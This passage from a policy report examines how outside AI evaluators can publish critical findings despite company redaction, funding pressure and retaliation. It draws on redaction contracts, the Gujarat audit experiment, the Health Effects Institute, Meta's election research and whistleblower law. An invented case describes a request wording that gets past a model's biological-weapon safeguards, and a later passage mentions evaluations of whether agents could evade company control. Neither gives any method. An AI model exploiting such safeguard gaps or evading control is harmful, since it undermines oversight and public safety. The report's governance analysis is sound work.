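The contract should also list what the company may never remove, including the evaluator's conclusions, the fact that a model failed a test and roughly how badly, the questions the company would not let the evaluator investigate, and the fact that material was redacted.

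The Canadian AI Safety Institute's advice, published in July 2026, is a useful starting point because it comes from a public body with no model to sell. It says evaluators should be as open as possible by default. They should publish the purpose and method of a test, the model's version and settings, the uncertainty in the results, and any conflicts of interest. The institute suggests that they consider withholding three kinds of material: hazardous test data, ways of defeating safeguards, and test questions that developers might use in training, which would spoil the test. Instead of publishing hazardous data, evaluators can describe how they built and checked the test, perhaps with made-up examples.

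Commercial sensitivity is not among those reasons. The institute was probably thinking more about tests that an evaluator designs and runs than about investigations inside a company, where an evaluator might read plans for the next model. Most companies would not sign a contract if its list of reasons left out trade secrets. But the institute's advice shows that an evaluator can report a great deal about a test without revealing commercially sensitive information.

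Its advice about test questions also complicates company review, because the company could train its next model on any questions included in the draft. The evaluator should be able to leave the questions out and show the company only enough examples to check the method.

A company could get around a closed list by calling everything a trade secret. Anthropic told METR that its October redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Much of that information would probably qualify for removal under any list a company would accept, so METR might still have lost most of its best evidence. A closed list mainly prevents a company from removing material because it is embarrassing.

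The contract can limit what readers lose to redaction by requiring the smallest change that protects the secret. For example, the evaluator could replace an exact number with a range, or describe a technique without naming it. Redactions of trade secrets could also expire after a year unless the company gives a reason to extend them. Both terms would take the company time, since someone would have to draft the substitutes and keep track of the dates.

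A list will also miss hazards nobody has thought of yet. The company should be able to ask for an emergency redaction of material not on the list, but someone else should decide whether the danger is real.

### Who settles disputed redactions?

Before the work starts, the evaluator and the company can agree on a neutral reviewer to settle disputes about redactions. The reviewer would see the full draft, compare each disputed passage with the list, and decide within about a week. For a question about pathogens, a specialist at a government institute might be the best choice.

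METR and Anthropic did not report using a neutral reviewer in October. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed something, but apparently could not appeal the removal. White says Anthropic continues to assess the trade-off between confidentiality and verification, so the company is judging its own claim. A neutral reviewer might have agreed with every redaction, and Anthropic could then have given the committee a much better answer than its own word.

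A reviewer can also delay publication. Immune Response used arbitration to try to stop publication of Kahn's Remune paper. To prevent such delays, the reviewer should rule only on the disputed passages, and the evaluator should be free to publish the rest on time. If the reviewer hasn't ruled by the deadline, the evaluator could leave out the disputed passage for a few more days, with a note in its place.

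Finding the reviewer may be harder than writing the clause. Few people understand these systems well enough to say whether a paragraph would help a competitor, and many of them have worked for a developer or hope to. Using a reviewer also means sharing the secret with one more person. Small assessments of public models will rarely justify the expense of hiring one.

### Telling readers what is missing

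Every report should say whether the company removed anything and whether the conclusions depend on the removed material. Companies have accepted this term most readily. METR's October assessment includes a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Because METR could say that most of its best evidence was missing, the Commons committee had more reason to question Anthropic.

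Such a statement depends on the evaluator's judgement of what is important, and METR left some redactions unmentioned in its pilot. A simple rule would be to mark every redaction and give its category. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, a staff member, Lucas Sato, listed the redactions in an online discussion: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said that none of this affected the conclusions or tone. The list contains no secrets, so METR could presumably have printed it in the report.

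Even naming the category of removed information can reveal a secret. If a report says that the company removed a sentence about a new chip, competitors learn that there is a new chip. The neutral reviewer could approve a vaguer label in these cases, but the evaluator should always be able to say that important evidence is missing.

Such a statement can't replace the public evidence that Cotra wants, but it at least shows readers how much trust the report requires.

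### Registration, and notice when a company withdraws

The terms above do not help if an assessment is quietly dropped before anyone writes a draft. To prevent this, the evaluator could publicly register the assessment before it starts, listing the company, the question, the publication rules and the expected report date. If the company withdrew, the evaluator would announce that too.

In the earlier invented example of 100 AI models, companies blocked 12 of the overseer's 16 critical reports, and readers could not tell which models those were. Suppose instead that a register lists all 100 assessments and the overseer also publishes its 84 favourable reports. Readers can then see which 12 reports are missing, and all 12 are about faulty models, so a company would gain little by blocking them.

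Real assessments also end for innocent reasons, such as a company cancelling a model or an evaluator running out of staff. If 12 of the favourable reports were missing for such reasons, half of the 24 missing reports would be about faulty models. Only a fifth of all the models are faulty, so a withdrawal would give readers reason to worry, but they would be wrong to treat it as an admission. The company should be able to publish its reason beside the notice.

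A company could avoid the notice by never formally withdrawing and instead postponing the work every month or leaving the evaluator waiting for a password. The register should therefore show an assessment as overdue when its expected date passes without a report. A company might also ask for a private rehearsal and register the real test only if the rehearsal goes well, so the contract has to count the rehearsal as part of the assessment.

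Registration also restrains the evaluator. An evaluator who tries many tests and reports the most alarming one can mislead readers as badly as a drug company that picks its best result. *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, says evaluators need to specify what they are evaluating for before they begin. It also says they may have to adjust a test as they go, for instance by rewording questions a model keeps refusing to answer. Evaluators should record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. A drug trial can usually keep to a plan, but a register for AI assessments would need to allow such changes and show them.

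The main drawback for companies is that an entry might reveal an unreleased model, but the entry need not name it. "Biological safeguards of an unreleased model" would reveal little to competitors, since every leading developer always has a model in preparation. If even that reveals too much, the registrar could keep the entry sealed until the model's release, or for six months at most if the company never releases it.

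### No punishment for a critical finding

An evaluator with a full right to publish may still hesitate if it expects to lose access afterwards. The contract should promise that the lab will not cut the evaluator's access or pay, or sue it, because of a critical finding.

Pay is the easiest of these to protect, because the company can pay in advance. Access is harder to protect, because a company that dislikes a report can retaliate without announcing it. It can let the agreement expire, answer emails more slowly, or take back favours unrelated to the assessment. METR, for example, uses its free model access for general research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so losing it would disrupt work that the company never asked for.

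A longer agreement helps, such as one that covers every major release for two years. It also helps to require the company to give written reasons for ending access early and to let the evaluator publish them. The company must still be able to dismiss an evaluator who leaks secrets or does careless work, so the neutral reviewer could decide whether the stated reason is genuine. The company may then have to keep a mediocre evaluator for longer than it would like.

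The company should promise not to sue the evaluator or its staff over any report that followed the agreed procedure. A small non-profit might give in to a much weaker threat than the one Immune Response made against Kahn and his university. The company would give up compensation for honest mistakes, which could be expensive, but it should keep the right to sue over deliberate falsehoods.

### No non-disparagement agreement

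An evaluator's job includes criticism, so a promise not to criticise defeats the purpose of hiring one. Banning such a promise from the main contract is simple, and the company loses almost nothing, because the confidentiality agreement already protects its secrets and defamation law already covers false statements of fact.

The clause could still reappear in a settlement, as it did in Olivieri's settlement with Apotex. A company could also put it in the terms for a later project, or in the severance agreement of an employee who moves to an evaluator. The evaluator's contract should therefore rule out any such promise about the same work, including in a settlement, and cancel existing ones between the company and the evaluator's staff. An evaluator that wants to settle could then no longer offer this promise in return, but making it would give up the freedom that made its reports worth reading.

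### An invented case: a model fails a safeguard test

In this invented case, a company plans to release a model on 1 August, and an evaluator is testing whether the model's safeguards stop it from helping someone make a biological weapon. On 15 June the evaluator finds that one way of wording requests gets past the safeguards in 60 of 200 attempts. It tells the company that day and sends a draft report on 22 June. The true failure rate for similar requests is probably between 24% and 37%, whereas the company had expected about 1%.

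Suppose first that the contract has an approval clause. The company says it is still considering the draft. On 1 August it releases the model and truthfully states in the documentation that outside experts tested the model's biological safeguards. The company may have repaired the safeguards by then, but nobody outside can tell. Mentioning the test is worse for readers than saying nothing, because they will probably assume the experts were satisfied.

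The terms of METR's 2026 pilot would also work here, although the pilot concerned a different risk, that people might lose control of AI agents. The company would receive a private report and then choose which non-public facts the evaluator could reveal. Those facts would include a failed test of an unreleased model. The company could leave at this point without the public learning that it had taken part. If it stayed, it could withhold the failure rate but could not veto the public report. The evaluator could write that it thought the safeguards were inadequate, and would probably warn readers that an important figure was missing. METR assessed models in February and March and published its pilot report in May, so this report might appear in mid-August.

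Under the proposed terms, the evaluator registers the assessment on 1 June, and the company has until 6 July to comment on the draft. The company asks the evaluator to remove the wording of the requests, the description of the filter they bypass, and the failure rate. The evaluator agrees to remove the first two but not the failure rate. On 13 July the neutral reviewer rules that the failure rate is not on the closed list, and the evaluator publishes the next day. The company repairs the safeguards, after which the requests succeed in only 6 of 200 attempts on 28 July, and it releases the model on time.

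| Date | What the public learns with an approval clause | With the pilot's terms | With the proposed terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Nothing | Nothing | An assessment of biological safeguards has begun |
| 14 July | Nothing | Nothing | The safeguards failed in 30% of attempts; the report omits two details |
| 1 August | The model is out, and experts tested its safeguards | The model is out | The model is out, and the failure rate has fallen to 3% |
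| Mid-August | Nothing more | The safeguards seemed inadequate, but a key figure is missing; or nothing, if the company left | Nothing more |
| 13 September | Nothing more | Nothing more | How the weakness worked, in general terms |

The last date is 90 days after the evaluator reported the flaw. Even then, the evaluator withholds the model's dangerous answers and the exact wording of any requests that still work on other companies' models.

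This case is easier than many real ones, because the company had more than six weeks to make repairs and nobody could attack a model that was not yet public. If the evaluator had found the flaw three days before the release, its report would have come out after the launch, though the register would at least have shown that an assessment of the safeguards was unfinished. If the model had already been in use, news of a 30% failure rate might have encouraged people to look for the weakness. The neutral reviewer could then reasonably have allowed a short delay in publishing the finding itself, perhaps the seven days that Project Zero gives for flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

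### Would companies still grant access?

A company can refuse to sign any of this. The law does not generally force developers to admit an evaluator of the evaluator's choosing.

In the example of the 100 models, if every company takes part but they block three quarters of critical reports, the overseer finds 16 faults and the public reads about 4. If strict terms drive away half the companies, and their models are as likely to be faulty as the rest, the overseer finds 8 faults and publishes all 8. The public then learns about twice as many, but the overseer misses 8 faults that it would otherwise have reported privately.

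On these numbers, three quarters of companies would have to refuse before strict terms left the public with fewer critical reports. But someone who cares mainly about fixing faults might reasonably prefer the weaker terms, as long as companies act on private warnings. The choice is also harder if the companies with the worst models are the first to refuse. The public would know about these refusals, though, if evaluators were free to say whom they had asked.

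Companies would find strict terms easier to accept if their competitors accepted the same ones and none could look for a more lenient evaluator. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms partly for this reason. Standard terms would also save money. METR used a law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), to help structure and negotiate its pilot with four companies. A university laboratory with two researchers could not hire lawyers for every test, but it could sign a standard contract.

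Some terms would burden companies so little that refusing them would be hard to explain, including the statement about redactions, the ban on non-disparagement agreements, and a fixed deadline for comments. The closed list and public notice of withdrawal are more demanding, and negotiators may have to compromise on them. Anthropic has already moved partway toward these protections by announcing in October that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. The review by Jurkovic and colleagues that month was still subject to a veto, but they expected different terms in future.

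### Researchers without a contract

Many people who test AI models use the public version and have never negotiated terms with the developer or signed a confidentiality agreement. They can therefore publish what they find without asking permission, but the developer can use its terms of service, which every user must accept, to stop them from testing.

*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reviewed the policies of seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside research. Their terms generally banned deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, which safety testing requires, so researchers risked losing their accounts or being sued. Some companies had suspended researchers who reported flaws. Yet many prominent developers had promised at the White House in July 2023 to encourage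 outsiders to find and report problems.

Suspending a critic's access does more damage in AI than it might elsewhere. A newspaper's critics can still read it in a library, but a researcher needs an account to see a model's answers. Without one, the researcher can't finish the study or check whether the company has fixed the fault.

The brief proposed that developers adopt safe harbours, which more than 350 researchers and advocates had also called for in a March 2024 open letter. The longer paper behind the brief describes two promises a company would make about good-faith research that follows the rules of coordinated disclosure: a legal promise not to sue people for it, and a technical promise not to suspend their accounts for it. A researcher needs both, since a promise not to sue is little use to someone whose account has been suspended.

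Developers fairly object that, under a broad safe harbour, someone who wants instructions for a nerve agent could claim to be testing the safeguards. The company cannot easily tell that person from a real tester by the requests alone. One proposal is for universities or other trusted bodies to vouch for researchers in advance. Brundage and colleagues favour "targeted" safe harbours that protect only people who follow established good practice, so that nobody escapes responsibility for real harm. This would exclude some capable amateurs, who find many of the flaws in ordinary software. Amateurs could perhaps qualify for protection by reporting a flaw promptly and keeping no more dangerous material than they need to prove it.

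A safe harbour also binds only those who offer it. A company cannot promise that prosecutors will leave a researcher alone, or that another business will not sue if a test damages its systems. Both the US Department of Justice and companies give traditional security researchers some protection, but Stanford HAI found nothing comparable for AI safety research.

Since then, companies seem to have done more for testers they choose than for those they don't. In 2025 OpenAI invited researchers to apply to look for a single prompt that would defeat GPT-5's biological safeguards, and offered $25,000 to the first to succeed. Participants had to sign a confidentiality agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and their findings. Confidentiality is reasonable for the prompts and answers, but the public has an interest in knowing whether anyone won. The embedded evaluators that OpenAI and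 Anthropic admitted in late 2026 also came by invitation.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still recommending that policymakers and developers introduce safe harbours, which suggests that they were not yet common. A company could introduce one by changing its terms of service, without waiting for a law or for its competitors. The safe harbour would not reveal any secrets, because these researchers see only what customers see.

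## Who should choose, pay and dismiss the overseers?

Even if a contract stops a company from blocking a report, the company can still choose not to hire the same evaluator again. As an invented example, suppose an evaluator's next job with a company is worth $1 million. If a mild report gives the evaluator a 90% chance of getting that job and a harsh one gives it 60%, harsh wording costs the evaluator $300,000 on average. If an outside body instead picks one of five qualified evaluators at random, the evaluator's chance is 20% either way, so harsh wording costs it nothing.

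Fees are only part of the pressure on overseers to withhold criticism. METR takes no fees, yet it left out some criticism of AI companies partly because it needed good relations with them. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) note in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that an evaluator's staff may still own shares in an AI company where they used to work, or hope for a job at one they are testing. Koivula and Tlaie also cite Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud before Enron collapsed.

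### False pollution reports in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether a report depends on who pays for it comes from factories in western India. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit, and many of them could choose and pay a private firm to do it. The state regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off firms that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. Even so, plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, which was usually less than it cost to take and analyse the samples, so some auditors were presumably not taking all of them.

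Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested another arrangement with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and moved about half of them, chosen at random, to a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
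- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. It ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

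Near the end, the colleges also took readings at plants still under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' honesty between the two groups.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | about 85% | about 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the colleges | about 56% | about 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

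The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Assuming auditors never wrongly reported that a plant exceeded a limit, about one in three reports of compliance were false under the old system, compared with about one in twelve under the new one.

The false readings clustered just inside the limit, where a plant was safe and its results didn't look suspiciously good. For airborne particles, auditors under the old system reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges found only 19% of plants in that range, and 59% over the limit.

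The most useful finding for AI is that some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants it had not chosen and was not paid by. The difference therefore can't be due to better auditors signing up for the new system. Most of the auditors probably reported honestly once doing so no longer lost them business.

The plants also became cleaner. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the four economists' own research network, reports a 28% fall in emissions. Most of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. The estimate also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks the estimate by a third to a half, though Duflo and colleagues have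 good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they could not say how much each contributed, but they saw reported pollution jump at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay. They also doubted that some parts would work alone. For instance, paying auditors from a central pool does little if the plant can still choose a lenient auditor. The old system already had certification and rotation, yet 29% of readings were still falsely reported as clean. This is discouraging because both are popular proposals for AI evaluators.

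Gujarat began requiring random assignment of auditors in 2015. According to J-PAL, plants now pay a fixed price for audits, and software picks the auditor so that neither the auditors nor the regulator's officials have any say in the choice.

### What the experiment leaves open

The Gujarat auditors sent their reports to the plant and the regulator, not to the public. The experiment shows that different incentives can make private reports more honest, but it doesn't show whether auditors would have been as frank in public, or whether plants would have fought harder against reports that their customers and neighbours could read. The neighbouring state of Maharashtra has since begun publishing star ratings of large plants, based on the government's own tests. J-PAL reports that, in a pilot, public ratings seemed to make the regulator more likely to take formal action against a plant. This preliminary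 evidence suggests that publication can strengthen enforcement even when the regulator already has the results.

The regulator in Gujarat could also punish plants, and in the year before the study it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of them. Even so, around 30% of plants in both groups submitted no audit in a typical year, and the new system did not clearly change that. Random assignment makes inspections more honest, but it doesn't ensure that they happen. Access is a bigger concern with AI companies, because they mostly admit evaluators voluntarily.

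Re-checking would also be harder. Two laboratories that measure smoke from the same chimney should get similar numbers, and an AI evaluator can rerun a test on a saved copy of a model. But many of METR's most important findings are judgements about incomplete evidence, such as whether AI agents could have evaded a company's control. If a second evaluator disagreed, nobody would know which was right. Paying evaluators to match the re-check would then reward conformity, so accuracy bonuses should probably be limited to repeatable measurements.

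### The Health Effects Institute

In the 1970s the US government and the car industry each had their own scientists studying the health effects of exhaust fumes, and neither side trusted the other's. In 1980 they set up the Health Effects Institute, a non-profit research body that both would fund. *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (Greenbaum, 2022), written when Greenbaum was the institute's president, describes how it works.

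The head of the Environmental Protection Agency and the main industry sponsors have to agree on the institute's board. The board then appoints two scientific committees without asking the sponsors. One committee chooses studies by open competition, and the other reviews the results. Sponsors can suggest priorities for the five-year research plan but have no part in selecting or supervising studies. Scientists may publish in journals, but must also give the institute a full report on every analysis they ran. The institute publishes that report with its review committee's commentary, whatever the results.

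The duty to report everything goes further than a right to publish, because scientists can't quietly drop a disappointing analysis and sponsors gain nothing by persuading them to. The institute can also see all the underlying data, which Kahn could not do in the Remune trial.

The Health Effects Institute's best-known test came after 1997, when industry groups and lawmakers questioned two large studies that linked fine particles in the air to early death and were the basis for new air pollution standards. The institute arranged an independent reanalysis, which confirmed the original findings in 2000, according to the institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2025). This is a good sign, since about half of the institute's core funding comes from companies that make engines. But the institute and its former president are the sources for most of this account, and one case doesn't show how the sponsors'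 priorities affected the questions the institute studied over 45 years.

The tobacco companies' research council also had a board of respected scientists and grantees who were free to publish. The institute differs mainly in having a second funder with opposing interests, who can object if the first tries to influence the board. That protection weakens if one funder leaves or if the two come to want the same thing. In July 2025 the EPA announced that it was closing its Office of Research and Development (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2025). The office was one of the EPA branches that the institute named as sponsors. The institute's 2025 report still listed the EPA as a whole as a sponsor, but the list did not include how much each sponsor gave.

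An AI version of the institute could work well for research on testing methods or on risks that all the leading models share, but less well for judging one company's model in the weeks before release. The institute avoids policy positions so that nobody can accuse it of favouring one side. An AI evaluator often can't be so reserved, because the public needs to know whether it thinks a company's safeguards are good enough.

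### Meta's election studies

In 2020, Meta let 17 outside academics work with its own researchers to study how its platforms Facebook and Instagram affected that year's US election. Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from the company. The Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram* says the academics agreed from the start that they would publish whatever they found without interference.

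The project also had an official observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, who spent more than 500 hours in meetings and read drafts, emails and the project's rules. When the first four papers appeared in July 2023, Wagner wrote in *Science* that the research was rigorous and trustworthy, but he called it "independence by permission" and said it should not be a model for future work. Hendrix (2023) interviewed him about his reasons in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

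The academics had the final say on methods, interpretation and wording. They lost control earlier in the process, in at least three places.

- Meta kept the raw data about individual users. The academics could check code and watch Meta's staff run an analysis on a shared screen, but they could not explore the data themselves.
- Meta could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds, and would not let the academics invent new features to test. One team asked for data on who followed whom, and Meta said no. After a journal had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that some network data would have been possible.
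- Meta guided the order of the work. Its researchers recommended starting with experiments that changed what users saw, which they also expected to show the smallest effects. Headlines about the first four papers duly suggested that Facebook was not to blame for political division.

Wagner was careful about attributing motives. Former employees told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. The network data might be an example of this, or just a misunderstanding. The academics also had their own reasons to begin with the experiments, which were the quickest studies to finish and the most likely to interest a leading journal.

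Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) claimed that the academics involved had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout". This is fair about how they wrote the papers, but too generous about how it was decided which papers they would write. Refusing a company's money doesn't make a researcher independent if the company holds the data and decides what research is possible. METR is in much the same position when it works inside an AI company.

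Some features are worth copying. The academics had their own press team. When Meta wanted to release its interpretation before the papers came out, they objected and Meta waited. Senior executives were not supposed to see the results until a few weeks before publication, which left them little time to pressure anyone. Wagner was also a useful safeguard, although he needed Meta's permission to be there. Without an observer, readers would probably never have learned about the network data. An AI company that admits evaluators could also admit someone like him, with a right to publish an account of what the evaluators asked for and what the company refused.

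### Paying and choosing AI evaluators

The main ways to fund outside evaluators differ in which ties to the company they cut.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donations, as at METR | Donors | Usually the company, by granting access | The company can stop inviting the evaluator |
| Company payment, as at OpenAI | The company | The company | The evaluator can lose both income and access |
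| Pooled fund | All the companies, by formula | The fund | The companies may control the fund |
| Government assignment | Taxpayers or a levy | A public body | Politicians may interfere |

METR depends on donations, and says it cannot accept any made or directed by employees of the leading AI companies. It also gets support from the UK AI Security Institute and a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. This funding makes METR unusually independent financially, except that AI companies let it use their models for free. METR could publish the value of each company's free access every year, so that readers could see how much it would lose by falling out with one of them.

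Few evaluators could fund themselves as METR does. Donations are hard to predict, and Koivula and Tlaie doubt that philanthropy can support enough evaluators for the testing that companies and governments now want. An evaluator might also hesitate to report that a risk is small if its donors worry about AI catastrophe, though having a wide range of donors reduces this pressure.

OpenAI promises that an assessor's pay never depends on the result, which removes the crudest kind of pressure. But the promise covers only the current job, and OpenAI is free to hire someone else for the next model. Still, company payment already exists and can grow with the industry, whereas a better system may take years to set up. An evaluator that accepts company payment could at least disclose what share of its income comes from each company.

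Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. In 2025 that would have been about $10 million to $50 million for a leading developer, roughly what a large American company pays its financial auditors. Cost is therefore a weak objection, at least for the biggest companies.

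Control of the fund is a bigger worry. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to start it and an independent non-profit to run it, with advice from industry and civil society. But the evaluators would be examining the Forum's own members. Without a sponsor whose interests oppose those members', the people running the fund could come to prefer evaluators who are competent, polite and interested in harmless questions, even if nobody gave an improper order. Requiring a government or a group of insurers to approve the board, as the EPA does at the Health Effects Institute, would make this less likely.

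A government could instead assign evaluators from an approved list, as Gujarat does. Few organisations have the skills to examine the most advanced models, and many of their staff once worked for the developers. A list of five might shrink to two after the government removes those with ties to the company. Random choice between two is still better than letting the company choose, because neither can win the job by being lenient. However, a company will sometimes get an evaluator that doesn't know its systems and have to spend weeks explaining them.

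Government funding also exposes overseers to pressure. In the autumn of 2025 the EPA cancelled a contract with the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, for a report on how to assess the combined effects of pollution and other burdens on communities. The Academies had already released an advance copy, but the cancellation left the report unfinished. The EPA gave no public explanation, according to a press release that NYU Law (2026) published from groups seeking the related records. A government that wants its country's AI companies to beat foreign competitors might similarly cancel the contract of an evaluator that reports bad news.

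As a reasonable compromise, companies would pay a compulsory share into a fund, and a board that they do not control would assign evaluators for fixed terms of a few years. A company could complain about its evaluator, but only the board could dismiss the evaluator. Companies would probably resist, because they would have to give a stranger access to their secrets. They could be allowed to reject one or two candidates without giving a reason, much as lawyers can reject some jurors.

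### Who checks the evaluators?

Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to disclose their financial relationships. They would also require a waiting period when someone moves between a developer and an evaluator, in either direction. They call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

They propose an accreditation programme and a non-profit "auditor of auditors" to enforce such standards. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to supervise the firms that audit listed companies. The new body would write standards for the government to approve, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

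The accounting precedent is only partly encouraging, because Congress gave auditors a supervisor but left companies to pay them. Three former heads of the US financial regulator supported compulsory rotation of auditors, but Congress did not adopt it. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues said they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of such auditors. Gujarat's old system shows the risk of certifying auditors without checking their work. The new body should therefore repeat a random sample of evaluations itself rather than rely on inspecting evaluators' qualifications and paperwork.

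The accrediting body could also become a new way to silence critics. If the largest developers dominated it, it might discipline an evaluator for "unprofessional" publication, and losing accreditation would harm the evaluator more than losing one client. Established evaluators could also gain control of the body and set requirements that only they can meet. Several of Brundage's co-authors worked for organisations that the body would supervise, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have both expertise and a stake in it. Its rules should explicitly bar it from withdrawing accreditation over an unfavourable conclusion reached by a sound method, and should let evaluators appeal to a court.

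Waiting periods further limit who can do oversight in a field with few experts. It would be sensible to stop Cunningham, the economist who moved from OpenAI to METR, from assessing OpenAI for a year or two, but a rule against his joining METR at all would have deprived it of someone who knew what to ask. The rules should be stricter for evaluators who move to labs, because an evaluator who expects to join a company next year has a reason to please it now.

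### Publication review inside a company

No fund or lottery can make internal researchers independent of their employer. But a company can decide in advance how it will treat their papers, before anyone knows which results will be embarrassing.

Government scientists have faced a similar problem. In 2006 James Hansen, a leading NASA climate scientist, complained that press officials were screening his lectures, papers and interviews. Within weeks, NASA changed its policy to let scientists give personal views if they labelled them as such. Its inspector general later found that the press office had played down climate research. In December 2010 the White House science adviser, John Holdren, told all federal agencies that press officers must never ask or direct scientists to alter their findings.

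AI companies could adopt that rule now. It would have barred a press officer at Google from asking for a "positive tone", but a research manager could still have asked for one. It also wouldn't address a reviewer who never replies. A fuller procedure for safety research might work as follows.

The company gets the same two weeks to review, and the same closed list of reasons for objecting, as with an outside evaluator. If it objects, it has to identify the passage and give its reason in writing. The author can then appeal to a senior scientist who does not report to the people responsible for products, lobbying or public relations. The scientist has to decide within another two weeks. The company keeps a record of every objection and appeal, which a board committee reads.

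The appeal is the most important part, because without it the same person can be responsible for both a company's reputation and research that might damage it. OpenAI's chief economist, for instance, reportedly answered to its head of global affairs. Written reasons would also help honest reviewers. Dean's complaint that Gebru's paper overlooked recent work would have been a request for extra references, and nobody would have needed to withdraw the paper.

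A company can reasonably object to having its name on poor research. It could let the author publish under a personal disclaimer, as NASA does, and add its own criticism. It will also worry that researchers will call everything "safety" to get a faster review, and some will. A paper on a new training method should get the slower review even if its authors think the method makes models safer. A busy reviewer facing a deadline may also refuse a paper on the last day just to be safe. The record of objections would show whether this was happening.

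The federal experience also shows that such policies are fragile. An executive order of May 2025 told agencies to drop the scientific-integrity policies adopted under President Biden and go back to older ones. The EPA's researchers had a right to speak about their findings, but that right was little help when the agency closed their office. An AI company could withdraw its policy just as easily unless it put the terms into employment contracts.

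### Could a board committee protect safety staff from dismissal?

Some laws already protect people whose jobs can bring them into conflict with their company's management. A bank in the European Union cannot remove its head of risk management without prior approval from the board in its supervisory role. EU law also forbids organisations from dismissing data protection officers for doing their jobs. An AI company could voluntarily give similar protection to its head of safety and to researchers who investigate incidents or work with outside evaluators.

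Managers would have to explain a proposed dismissal to a committee of independent directors, and the researcher could reply before the committee voted. If the company suspected a leak, it could suspend the researcher's access at once but would keep paying them until the decision. The committee would then publish one or two sentences on whether it had found a breach of an existing rule.

At OpenAI, such a committee could have asked in October 2026 which rule Korbak had broken and when it took effect. Even if the committee had agreed with the company about all three researchers, their colleagues would have known that someone outside management had seen the evidence. The researchers wrote to OpenAI's oversight bodies only after they had lost their jobs, when any mistake was much harder to correct.

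Directors can't supervise every personnel decision, so the company would have to limit the protection to perhaps a few dozen people. Managers could still get rid of a protected researcher by moving them to dull work, taking away their computing power or abolishing their whole team. The committee could treat these actions as dismissals if they happened within a year of a critical finding, but it would often have to guess the managers' motives.

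Toner's loss of her seat on OpenAI's board suggests that the committee members need protection too. Members could serve fixed terms that management cannot shorten, hold no shares in the company, and have their own budget for lawyers and technical advice. If a member leaves early, the company should let them publish the reason.

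## Do whistleblower laws protect an overseer who publishes?

Whistleblower laws in the United States mostly protect people who tell their employer or the government about a danger, and do little for people who publish it. The European Union and the United Kingdom protect some publication, but only under strict conditions. Most of these laws cover outside evaluators poorly, because evaluators usually work for someone other than the company they criticise.

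Whistleblower protection can depend on who receives the report, as a case at Boeing shows. Matthew Neumann and Nicholas Tides audited the company's financial controls, and in 2007 they told a Seattle newspaper what they saw as serious problems with that work. Boeing dismissed them. They sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees of listed companies who report fraud. They lost in 2011, when a federal appeals court ruled that the Act protects reports to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress, but not to the press. The constitutional right to free speech would not have helped them, because it restrains the government, not private employers.

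### Five questions to ask of each law

The table compares the laws and proposals on five points: whom each protects, what they may report, who may receive the report, whether publication counts as protected reporting, and what remedy is available if the employer retaliates.

| Law and status | Whom it protects | What they may report | Recipients | Publication | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of the state's AI transparency rules | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | No | Court orders, lawyers' fees, other state remedies |
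| New York Labor Law, section 740, in force | Employees and some individual contractors, current or former | Breaches of law; substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors, public bodies | No | Reinstatement, lost pay, sometimes punitive damages |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a Senate bill, and the nearly identical 2026 defence-bill amendment | Employees and contractors, current or former | Breaches of federal law; failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger; security lapses | Regulators, police, Congress, the employer | No | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |
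| Great American AI Act, a 2026 discussion draft | The same | Breaches of federal law; possibly dangers | The same | No | The same |
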